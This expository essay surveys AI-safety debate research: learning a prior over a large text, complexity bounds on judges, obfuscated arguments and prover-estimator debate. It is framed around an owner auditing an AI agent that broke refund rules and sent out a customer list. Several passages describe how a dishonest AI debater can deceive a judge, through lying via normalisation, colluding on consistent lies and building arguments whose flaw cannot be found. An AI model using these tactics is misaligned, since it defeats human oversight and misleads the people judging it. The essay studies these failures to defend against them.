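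In the argument over the customer list, B could now cite a passage in Z to argue that owners object to 85% of transfers that go to new addresses and do not appear in the agent's notes. A might reply, citing another passage, that this address belongs to a backup company and that hundreds of other businesses send files there without complaint. The owner's logs contain no explanation of the address, so someone who had read all 3 million words would have objected, but with Z the owner can reach the right answer.

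But the judge has to treat the two kinds of quotation differently. A line from the logs is evidence, and the judge can ask whether it is true. The judge has to accept a line from Z as true for the sake of argument, and how reliable that line is depends on how well the search for Z went. Whether Z is plausible has to be judged in separate debates about Prior(Z). Christiano acknowledged that this requires somewhat more of debate, which has to produce sensible prior probabilities as well as correct answers.

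Another commenter, jon_crescent, asked why debaters who can handle a huge Z could not simply quote from D. Part of the answer is that Z should be much smaller than D and can be reused for many questions. Christiano added that something still has to work out what D implies, and do so at least as well as ordinary machine learning would. In Barnes's example, one debater says that a certain kind of physics problem is easier to solve by comparing energies, and the other prefers to add up forces. Neither can prove the point by logic, but if Z records which method has worked better, the judge can look it up.

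The library, Z, might contain trillions of words, too many to write down. Christiano's solution was a second model, Mz, that produces any part of Z on request. In the simplest version, Mz receives a number i and returns the i-th word. Christiano expected this to be unworkable and preferred a tree, in which Mz explains a complicated idea using slightly simpler ones, and explains those using still simpler ones, until a person can read the result. Training would search over a compact code, z, from which Mz can generate the tree, rather than over the text itself.

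About a year later, Christiano told jon_crescent that he had "generally moved away from that kind of perspective". The ordinary network's weights are already a condensed version of D, and Z only has to compete with them. So Christiano now expected Z to be about the same size as the network and reflect its structure, instead of coming from a second model. For the time being, he was working on the case where people have plenty of time to study Z. If that worked, he expected that extending the method to people with less time would be straightforward.

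Barnes, who had been thinking along similar lines, suggested that Z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, and that training could adjust the network and the notes together. This is because describing in words everything that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has learned would be hopelessly inefficient. People reading the notes could see, for example, whether the part that recognises huskies relied on parts that detect fur and pointed ears, or on one that detects snow. Wrong notes would lead people to wrong answers on D, so training would tend to correct the notes. This scheme has a lot in common with interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks.

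Even a successful search could produce a Z that people cannot use. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The search might find a Z that accurately predicts the camera's pictures but contains nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". People could work out from it what the camera would show, but not whether the diamond was still there. A Z for the transfers could likewise predict what owners write to their agents afterwards without containing any concept of permission. ARC was looking for worst cases and did not argue that this one was likely. It also mentioned an unusual form of debate in which the debaters themselves propose versions of Z and the training data is used to choose between them.

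### Putting a probability on the whole library

Somebody still has to estimate Prior(Z), the probability that everything in the library is true. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) consists mostly of Geoffrey Irving's notes from January 2021, when he could not see how people would make that estimate, even with help from machines.

Irving's example has four ways of saying that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf, and a fifth statement, that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each statement has a probability of 0.9. If one of the statements about huskies is true, the other three almost certainly are too, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. Tomatoes have nothing to do with huskies, so the probability that all five statements are true is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Multiplying all five probabilities gives 0.59, which is much too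 low.

The error grows with the length of the text. For 100 paraphrases of one statement, multiplying their probabilities gives a log prior of −10.5, when the correct figure is about −0.1. The difference is bigger than the 9.2 points that separated Z1 from Z2 at the start, so a good text could lose because it repeats itself. Treating separate claims as if they must all be true or all be false would be just as wrong. If a library contains 1,000 unrelated statements and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000.

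Multiplying only across groups of paraphrases would require a line between one group and the next, and there is no obvious place to draw it. A neural network can generate a long series of statements that starts with huskies and ends with tomatoes, with each one only slightly different from the last. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which a network did much the same with real sentences, and most of the sentences in between were grammatical. One series went straight from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". A library that contained both as plain statements would have a probability of zero, so the statements in Z probably need probabilities of their own.

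A dishonest debater could exploit this. Suppose the owner asks which day in December will bring the most orders. In one debate, the debater gives the 3rd a probability of 20%. In another it gives the 4th 20%, and so on for all 31 days. Each figure looks reasonable, but together they come to 620%. Irving called this trick lying via normalisation, where normalisation means making the probabilities of rival possibilities add up to 100%. He pictured a ring of related statements too long for a single debate to cover. A debater could exaggerate the probability of whichever stretch was under discussion, and no judge would see enough of the ring to notice. A working version of Christiano's scheme would have to sample statements from all around the ring, estimate the total probability for the whole ring, and lower the probabilities if the total was too high.

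People form opinions of whole books mostly through arguments that involve a few statements at a time. Irving hoped something similar might work for Z. His "n-way assumption" is that one can calculate the probability of the whole text from the probabilities of groups of n statements, where n is small enough for a person to handle.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the probabilities of pairs of statements don't always determine the probability that all the statements are true together. Take three statements about one roll: that it is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 2 or 3. Each has a probability of a half, and any two are both true a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true together. Now change the last statement to "1 or 4". The probability of each statement and each pair stays the same, but all three are now true a quarter of the time,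 when the die shows 1. A debater could therefore report every pair correctly and still mislead the judge about how likely all three are to be true together. Similar examples exist for larger groups, so the assumption can only be an approximation.

### Halving the text, and questioning a debater across debates

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that ordinary debate could handle the problem. Suppose debater A puts the probability of Z at 10⁻³⁰. A splits the text in two and gives the first half a probability of 10⁻¹³ and the second half a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ if the first is true. Debater B says that the total should be 10⁻²⁴, because the second half deserves 10⁻¹¹. They split the second half the same way and keep splitting whichever part they disagree about until it is a single sentence. For a text of a million sentences, this takes only about 20 rounds.

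Irving replied that the method seemed to rely on the n-way assumption with n equal to 2, since the judge only ever considers one or two statements. Shah answered that the judge's last question is harder, because it concerns the probability of one sentence given all the others in Z. The judge cannot look that up, so the debaters would have to keep arguing and quote other parts of the text. Shah asked why debate would work on any other question about a large text if that was impossible. Irving said that debate can work for some questions and not for others. Neither could say what the rest of such a debate would look like, and Irving took this as evidence that a workable method might not exist, or would at least take effort to find.

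Shah's method looks fine for the claim that a husky is a type of dog. A debater can say that nothing else in Z bears on the claim, and an opponent who disagrees can quote the passage that does. The method has difficulty with a sentence whose probability depends slightly on each of thousands of others, because no short quotation would show the judge their combined effect.

Shah also worried that as debaters became more intelligent, they would find the cases where the n-way assumption fails and use them to deceive. Irving thought this need not happen. Computers round off numbers, but for some calculations mathematicians can prove that the rounding errors stay small, so no one, however intelligent, can find an input that makes them large. If researchers similarly understood how badly the n-way assumption could fail, they could allow a margin of safety. But Irving was unsure whether the scheme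 would work at all.

Hubinger suggested a way to catch inconsistent debaters. In ordinary cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of its opponent that does not know what the opponent has since said. Barnes told Filan that developers can do this by saving a copy of the model from earlier in the debate, and that it makes debaters stick to a consistent story. But it only reveals contradictions within a single debate. Irving had borrowed an example of a contradiction between debates from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. Government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it does not. A model could recommend the stimulus in one debate and the higher wage in another, and neither judge would see the contradiction.

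Hubinger would let debaters question a copy of the first debater that has not seen the question under debate. They could ask it about something else and show the judge that the answers conflict. In the December example, B could ask the copy about each of the 31 days and add up the replies. The judge would need to read only 31 numbers to see that they total 620%.

This works because the contradiction fits into a short transcript. Hubinger conceded that some contradictions might be spread over too many statements to show to a person, and so would go uncorrected. One remedy might be to let the transcript contain links that the judge can follow with a model's help. In theory, the method could then settle many more questions, but Hubinger thought the practical value of this was very unclear.

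### Has anyone built it?

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to build the full scheme. In 2021, Barnes said the researchers had no version in mind that seemed likely to work, although the direction looked right. The nearest experiment is probably *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), which trained a model to learn new concepts from a few examples, as people do. The model generates possible rules in ordinary English, translates each into a computer program and checks how well the program fits the examples. The experiment adjusted the model's prior over these rules until its conclusions matched people's judgements, without anyone having to write down a rule or say how plausible it was.

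This may be a practical way to learn Prior(Z) when Z is a single sentence. It does not address Irving's problem, which only arises when a text contains many statements. Also, the computer applied each rule in the experiment, whereas in Christiano's scheme people must apply Z, or debaters must apply it in front of them.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* raises the question of whether it is time to give up on the scheme and work on interpretability instead. In a comment, Irving liked the question but doubted that interpretability would avoid the difficulty. If part of what a model has learned is statistical, any tool that explains that part to people will have to simplify it, and somebody will have to decide how much error is safe.

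## How little of the context the judge must read: the proofs

Suppose the owner of the mail-order business told the agent never to refund more than $50, and wants to know how often it broke this rule. This time the log has 1,048,576 entries of about 30 words each, and reading them all would take a working year.

Debater A answers that 40 entries break the rule, and debater B disagrees. A then has to split the log in two and give a count for each half, say 25 and 15. The counts must add up to 40, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong. B picks a half, and A splits that half in the same way. After 20 halvings only one entry is left, and A has said whether it breaks the rule. The owner reads the entry, and A wins if A was right about it.

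The owner has read 30 words of the log and checked 20 small sums. A randomly chosen entry would reveal almost nothing about the total, but this one lets the owner judge A's total because of how the debaters arrived at it. If A's first count was right, A can give correct counts at every step, and B can never reach an entry that proves A wrong. If the first count was off by even one, an honest B can follow the error down until the owner can see it. A therefore does best to count correctly from the start.

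Irving and colleagues described this debate for counting the prime numbers below a huge limit, where the judge only has to do sums and test whether one number is prime. Both debaters still have to go through the whole log, because B must count the entries in each half to know which figure is false.

### What debate can decide in principle

The same 2018 paper proves a general theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Polynomial" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom a debate of polynomial length leads to the right answer if both debaters play optimally. One problem in PSPACE is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A computer could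 try every possible game one at a time, which takes little memory but far longer than the age of the universe.

A polynomial-time judge alone can solve only the problems in the class P. With one debater to propose solutions, the judge can also handle problems in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, as with a large sudoku. If an opponent can reply, and the first debater can then answer the reply, the judge can handle still more problems.

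The proof works by alternating moves. "Black can win from here" means that there is a move for Black such that, for every reply by White, there is another move for Black, and so on until Black is ahead on points. By a standard textbook result, every PSPACE problem can take this form:

there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) is true

Here q is the question and H is a check that the judge can do quickly. Debater A claims that the statement is true and chooses the odd-numbered moves (x₁, x₃ and so on), while debater B chooses the even-numbered ones. If the statement is true, A has a good move whatever B does, and if it is false, B has a good reply to anything A tries. At the end, the judge only has to compute H for the one sequence of moves the debaters chose.

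Halving explains why the theorem limits memory but not time. A computation is a series of memory states, each following from the last by a simple step. If A claims that a computation ends in "yes" after 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, A can state what the memory held at the midpoint and B can dispute one half. After 40 halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. This works only if each state is short enough to write down.

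Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem also doesn't by itself reduce how much the owner must read, because a judge who reads every word of the log once is still a polynomial-time judge.

### Counting the bits that the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how much the judge has to read. They considered yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits, each a 0 or a 1. Both debaters see the whole input. One argues for yes and the other for no, and they take turns writing for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then reads individual bits of the input or the transcript, choosing each one based on the bits already read.

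The debate query complexity (DQC) of a question is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the right verdict, provided the debater on the right side plays well. DQC counts only the bits the judge reads, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

Suppose a circuit of s gates computes the answer, where each gate combines two bits into one. Debater A writes down the output of every gate. Debater B then either accepts the result or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ s bits, and then A's values for the gate and its two inputs, which takes 3 more. This gives the bound

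DQC ≤ log₂(s) + 3

If A's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct gates working on the real input would have given the right answer. If A made no mistake, B has no wrong gate to point to. For a circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates, A's transcript would fill about 137 gigabytes, but the judge reads only 43 bits, 40 of which give the gate's number.

The debate about refunds can use the same trick. A writes down a running total after every entry, B points to the entry where the total goes wrong, and the owner reads that entry and the totals before and after it. This replaces the 20 halvings with a single step. But A has to commit to all million totals before B chooses, or A could adjust them to suit the challenge. Cross-examining a copy of A that has not seen B's choice has the same effect.

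Some questions require the judge to read even less. If the owner only asks whether any entry breaks the rule, B can name an entry in 20 bits, and the judge needs one more bit to learn whether it breaks the rule. No judge could manage with fewer than 21 bits. Changing any one entry could change the answer, so for each entry there must be some debate in which the judge looks at it. A judge who reads ℓ bits has one place to look first, two possible places to look second, four third, and so on, which adds up to at most 2^ℓ − 1 places. That number must be at least n, so ℓ must be more than log₂ n. A judge who chooses at random and errs up to a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

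The main result of the paper is an exact match between two classes:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE, except that the program may also use an extra string of polynomial length, which must be the same for all inputs of a given length. O(log n) means at most some constant times log n. To prove that the judge need read only O(log n) bits for any problem in PSPACE/poly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from the 2018 debate, whose judge does a polynomial amount of work. They have A write out the judge's calculation as a circuit and B point to a faulty gate. The circuit's size is polynomial in n, and the logarithm of a polynomial is at most a constant times log n, so O(log n) bits are enough.

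In the other direction, a judge who reads a × log₂ n bits can only ever look in about nᵃ places, so a polynomial number of rounds is enough, and a look-up table on the crib sheet can describe everything the judge does.

The paper gives the example of a million-bit input, which it says takes around 20 queries however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum, but the guaranteed figure depends on the size of the circuit. If the circuit has n² gates, an input of 2²⁰ bits needs 2⁴⁰ gates, which is the 43-bit case above. In both cases the judge reads a tiny fraction of the input. It would also be hard to prove that any problem in NP needs many more queries than the minimum. Proving that one needs log₂ n + 6 bits would show that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best such bound known at the time was about 5n.

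A bit is a poor measure of human effort, though, because one bit might record whether a refund was over $50 and another whether the owner would mind a particular email. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions to people would change the total, and whether the results hold when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters don't know.

### Limiting the honest debater's work

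These theorems also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls too strong. A real debater might know that its opponent is wrong and still be unable to find the flaw. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

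The proofs represent people by a human oracle, a function that returns a person's answer to a small question. The debaters have to predict those answers. If solving a problem takes T steps, some of which are questions to the oracle, debater A writes out all T steps and debater B names a faulty one. The judge checks that step using at most one human answer. Each debater's work is roughly proportional to T log T.

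The tradeoff is that the method covers a smaller class of problems than PSPACE. The debaters must be able to write out reasoning that careful people could check in full, given enough time. The owner's question seems to meet this condition, since a person with enough time could read the whole log.

Computer scientists could already check a calculation using one untrusted model and no opponent. A 1992 theorem covers all of PSPACE, but its method turns the calculation into algebra, which requires a formula for every step. Nobody has a formula for the owner's judgement, and the theorem fails once the calculation includes questions to a black box. Debate avoids this problem by having two models compete.

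In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which is truthful. They prove that a single model is enough when the result would hold even if a small share of the answers were wrong. If it would hold with 1% of them wrong, the judge needs on the order of a hundred spot checks, with further factors in some versions. This method would suit a question such as whether most of the agent's emails were polite. But one entry in a million can decide whether the agent did anything objectionable, and spot checks would probably miss that entry.

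The 2023 paper also covers questions that people answer differently, for which the oracle says yes with some probability. Irving and colleagues had noticed in simulations that if A can choose how each uncertain step turns out, A can pick outcomes that are individually plausible but together extremely unlikely. In the new protocol, A states a probability and both debaters supply a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of their sum decides the outcome, so neither debater can control it alone.

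B may dispute the probability at any step. In the paper's example, a model reviews research on caffeine and learning, and excludes a study after estimating a ¾ chance that a person would find it clearly flawed. If B objects, people assess only that study, and A wins if close to ¾ of them find it clearly flawed.

Suppose that when the probabilities of all the small answers shift by at most δ, the probability of the final verdict shifts by at most K × δ. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K² but not with the length of the calculation, though it can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million answers to estimate, to within 1/600, the share of people who would say yes. Researchers seldom try to keep the constants small in proofs like this, and a practical version could probably use far fewer answers.

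A verdict based on an average has a K of about 1. But if a person's objection to any single entry is enough for a verdict of misbehaviour, K can be as large as the number of entries, because tiny changes in probability can add up across them. The protocol saves human effort only while K is well below √T, which is 1,024 for a calculation of 1,048,576 steps.

### Does an owner reading the log work like this?

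The proofs require an agreed procedure that builds the verdict from small steps. Counting refunds has such a procedure, and an objection that rests on a few passages also fits quite well. In the argument over the customer list, B argued that there is a transfer such that, for every passage that seems to excuse it, another passage defeats the excuse. This argument has the alternating form from the PSPACE theorem, and the owner had to read only the few passages the debaters quoted.

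However, none of those passages was damning alone. A log of 1,048,576 entries contains about 2 × 10¹⁷ groups of three. Naming one group takes only 60 bits, so the judge still has little to read. But no debater could check every group, so it would need a good idea of where to look.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the difficulty of catching a lie depends on the rule that combines the small answers. In its example, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it. If A says that two-thirds do when at most half do, A must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. B then has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie by checking a random paper from A's two-thirds. If A instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one lie is enough to change the result, and B may have to check all 50.

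Their protocol makes A lose if the argument is too sensitive to single errors. They measure this sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds case and equals the number of parts when every part must be true. If the argument has d levels, finding the flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ checks. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better if asking is the only way to get information about human judgement. "The agent did nothing objectionable" requires all 1,048,576 entries to be acceptable, so somebody has to consider every one. In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters do this.

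An owner who reads for 200 hours doesn't follow such a rule. By week six they might distrust the agent because of its tone, dozens of small shortcuts and an apology that came too late. One could try treating the reading as a computation in which each page changes the owner's state of mind. The original log has 3 million words, or 12,000 pages. A would describe the owner's state of mind halfway through, B would dispute one half, and after 14 halvings they would be arguing about a single page.

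But nobody can write down a state of mind in enough detail for this, and the owner could not say whether someone in one such state would move to another after reading one more page. A could also make the imagined reader react slightly too leniently to every page without any single reaction looking wrong. Irving and colleagues were confident about combining evidence only where the combination is as simple as addition. The holistic reading therefore does not meet the first requirement unless the owner can say what the verdict depends on.

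The owner's judgements partly meet the requirement for reliable answers to small questions. To tell whether a refund was over $50, the owner needs only a single log entry. But whether a curt email to a customer was acceptable may depend on a month of earlier emails, and an owner who sees only that email might answer differently from one who has read them all. The 2023 protocol allows for random variation in the judge's answers, but not for consistent errors.

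The judge may also find the argument hard to follow. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which a human judge can understand only three at a time. The PSPACE theorem still holds for such a judge, but they thought people might make more mistakes when judging this way.

Strong play depends on the debaters' training, not on how the owner reads. The theorems describe the best possible play, and play that is close to the best may still be far from honest. Training could also cycle. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that one of them could win by lying again. Training against earlier versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this. The safety argument by Buhl and colleagues requires developers to show that training has come close to an equilibrium.

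### A winning argument that training may not find

Even if the right answer always has a winning argument, the debaters still have to discover which arguments win. The earlier proofs mostly assume the judge's behaviour is known. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) studies debaters who know only that their judge belongs to some set of possible judges. For each new question, debater A gives an answer, the debaters argue, and they learn the judge's verdict but never the true answer. A wrong answer from A counts as a mistake even if the judge accepts it.

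The "debate learning dimension" is the number of mistakes the best deterministic strategy makes when the debaters work together and the questions are chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible. If this number is infinite, no deterministic strategy can guarantee a limit on mistakes. This can happen even when every correct answer has a winning argument.

In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly, and A can use either a good argument or a weak one. The good argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever B replies, while the weak one leads the judge to adopt B's reply. A has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If B agrees, A wins, has no reason to change, and gives the wrong answer forever. If B always contradicts A, A drops each losing combination of answer and argument, and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

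If B's goal is to minimise its losses against the strongest possible opponent, contradicting A is no better than any other strategy, because that opponent wins every time. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose measuring B only on debates it could have won. Ordinary self-play would probably also teach B to contradict A, because it rewards B for beating the opponent it actually faces.

The better measure does not always help. In another example, opposed debaters who do as well as possible by it can still get half the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. For most questions in this example, one of two arguments is convincing, and which one it is follows no pattern, so A can give the right answer and still lose.

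Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. These debaters share the goal of making few mistakes, but developers cannot reward that directly when nobody knows the true answers. Irving and colleagues had warned that if both debaters earn rewards for seeming honest, they could agree on lies that sound consistent.

People are more predictable than the judges in these examples, and language models have already learned a lot about what persuades people. Training on the owner's logs might therefore go much better, although the proofs about judging do not guarantee it. Wrong verdicts make learning harder still, because k of them can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times the debate learning dimension, whereas in ordinary learning from labels, a learner can limit the harm from k wrong labels to about k mistakes, plus a smaller term.

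## False arguments whose flaw cannot be found

In the debate about refunds, B could expose a false total because B had counted the entries in each half of the log and knew which figure was wrong. But a debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument for it is false. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported that a dishonest debater can often build arguments that put its opponent in this position. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

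### How debates about physics went wrong

Barnes and Christiano had people who knew physics debate hard physics problems in front of judges who did not. They recruited the judges online and kept those who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. One problem was to work out what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt.

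At first the dishonest debaters relied on familiar tricks. One used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice plus the air bubble inside it. Cross-examination dealt with this. Nobody can save an earlier copy of a person, so a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answered the questions. Other debaters steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers divided arguments into separate claims and let a debater give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next. As Barnes explained to Filan, a debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, reach the mistake, and gain back more than they gave up.

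That rule is useless to an honest debater who doesn't know where the mistake is. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, including the one about icebergs. In one such argument, the false answer "It speeds up" depended on two smaller claims, which depended on others. The only apparent way to find the flaw was to check every claim, because the early claims didn't show which half of the argument contained it.

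The formal version of their recipe is short. Suppose debater A has to defend a false conclusion, F. A picks a claim P that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

1. P is true.
2. If P is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the first if P is false and the second if P is true. An opponent who cannot tell whether P is true does not know which one to attack. A then defends both statements in the same way, using new claims, which makes four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 statements is false.

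If an argument has 1,000 steps and neither side can locate the one false step, a challenge to a random step succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Having a 95% chance of catching the false step at least once would take about 3,000 debates. The training signal for such an argument would barely differ from the signal for an honest one. If the judge is wrong about 1% of individual steps, an honest argument of this length loses 1% of its debates and the false one loses about 1.1%.

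### Why asking for more detail does not help

Asking A to explain the step that B challenges is unlikely to expose the flaw. That step is true 999 times out of 1,000, and more detail only confirms it. If B happens to challenge the false step, A can split it into further steps that hide the flaw again.

The judge also can't reject every argument that B says has a flaw somewhere, because B can say this about a true argument too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison. Less than half of each argument already took about 30 claims. When the debaters disagreed about a claim at the end of a branch, the probabilities they gave it were at most as far apart as roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which was probably too much to ask.

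Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to find a factor to say which, and that is much harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain why finding a factor is so hard. They found nothing similar that would alert a judge to the false physics arguments.

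The experimental evidence is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that the trick works. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone could become good at writing them with practice, but they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes later wrote that the recipe plausibly fails for many claims. Still, a model that trains on many thousands of debates gets far more practice than anyone in these experiments did.

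### Which questions about the logs invite such arguments

An obfuscated argument must have steps whose truth neither debater can settle. Suppose the agent sent out a customer list in week three, but A divides the owner's logs into 1,000 batches and claims that the agent sent out no customer list in any of them. One of these 1,000 steps is false, and B can point to it because B has read every batch. The size of the context alone therefore doesn't stop B from finding the flaw, as long as a single passage contradicts the false claim and B reads well enough to have noticed it.

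B might instead conclude that the agent gradually became pushier with customers who complained, based on thousands of small signs in the wording and timing of its emails. A can again divide the logs into 1,000 batches and claim that each contains only ordinary customer service, but now B has no passage that plainly contradicts any of these claims. If the signs are countable, such as late replies, the debaters can settle the matter with running totals, but tone is harder to count. A can also offer explanations that the logs neither confirm nor rule out, such as that customers had phoned to ask for firmer reminders.

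B might still be right, and might have good evidence from the many other agents' logs it has processed. Barnes cited Christiano's example of the same difficulty, in which a model learns to translate a language without being shown any translations. The model may correctly infer a word's meaning from thousands of uses, none of them decisive, and so be unable to give a short argument for it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust an argument only if random challenges would expose it when it is false. Random challenges work if the argument is short, or if it can be false only by containing many errors. If it is short enough for a checker to read every step, the debaters might as well write it out in full, as they do in doubly-efficient debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that they often can't, because reasoning that is brief for an AI system may become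 too long to write out once it is broken into steps that a person can judge.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate in which B can win without finding the flaw. The first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed. In the corrected version of July 2026, A is the prover, B is the estimator, and the game goes like this:

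1. A answers the question yes or no. B gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. A says whether B's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. B gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random, using B's probabilities, and works out whether the claim from step 2 would then be true. A earns or loses points depending on how this compares with B's earlier probability.
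5. A picks one subclaim. B's probability for it is now the one in dispute, and the game returns to step 2.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and A earns or loses points by comparison with that verdict.

In each round, A's reward is

w × s × (v − p)

where p is B's probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. A chooses s, which is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight w grows from round to round and reaches 1 when the person judges. A also receives a small opening payment if its answer matches a random draw from B's first probability. Whatever A gains, B loses.

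Suppose A splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. B has already said that the claim is false. B now says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with B's first answer, so A earns nothing for inconsistency. If A picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, A earns 0.1 when the person finds it true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when the person finds it false. A therefore averages zero, and would also average zero by saying that 90% is too high.

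A can gain only by predicting the direction of B's errors, and A cannot do that when an argument confuses both debaters. The opening reward does not help A either, because B gave A's false answer a probability close to zero. An honest A can expect to receive that reward, so training should favour honesty.

If B gives a true claim too low a probability, an honest A says so. B can stay consistent by giving at least one subclaim too low a probability as well. A then picks that subclaim and keeps tracing the error through further subclaims until the person gives a verdict. If B instead gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, A earns points because they don't match B's earlier probability. The weights grow so that this gain exceeds whatever A lost in earlier rounds.

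### Stable and unstable arguments

B can beat some true arguments by spreading a large lie across many steps. Suppose a true argument has nine steps, all of which have to hold. B can say that the conclusion is 90% likely to be false and justify this by giving each step a 10% chance of being the one that fails. B is then wrong by 90 percentage points about the conclusion but by only 10 about any single step, so A gains little by picking one step to challenge.

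Now suppose A offers nine pieces of evidence, all of them sound, and the conclusion holds if at least five are. If the judge gives each piece a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong pieces is 0.9. The conclusion fails only if at least five are wrong, and the probability of that is at most 0.9 / 5, or 18%, however the errors are correlated. B therefore cannot turn 10-point errors about the evidence into a 90-point error about the conclusion.

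This is the stability condition, which defines the sensitivity number ρ exactly. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. The argument from nine pieces of evidence has a ρ of 1.8, and the argument with nine steps has a ρ of 9, so a limit of 2 would allow only the first. Presenting a long chain of steps in smaller stages doesn't lower its overall ρ. The argument with 1,024 statements has a ρ of only 2 at each of its ten splits, but these multiply, so the ρ of the whole argument is still 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

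If A has only unstable arguments for a true answer, it may lose. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this as erring on the side of safety, because a dishonest A gains nothing from unstable arguments either. It suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use debate for the less precise ones.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it solved the original problem. In comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes pointed out that it is always safe to ignore any argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is telling such arguments from honest ones with the same structure, and the new rules reject both. These rules do not handle the physics examples from 2020, although Barnes thought the honest debaters there might have done better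 with more independent lines of evidence. Extra evidence makes an argument more stable but also longer, and it helps only if the lines are independent.

For the owner's logs, B would also have to know roughly what A knows. Irving expects this if both are copies of the same model, but not if A is much stronger. Each split would have to be small, because the bound on B's work contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. For q = 9, this factor is about 134 million. Thousands of weak signs would therefore need many levels of splitting, and the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows with ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one using the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator another way.

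### Challenging steps at random, with the right weights

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol accepts the same class of stable arguments but does not ask B for probabilities. A splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If those answers do not support the claim, or if the argument's ρ is over the limit, A loses immediately. Otherwise B picks a subclaim at random, and A has to defend its answer to it in the same way. This repeats until a person can judge the remaining subclaim.

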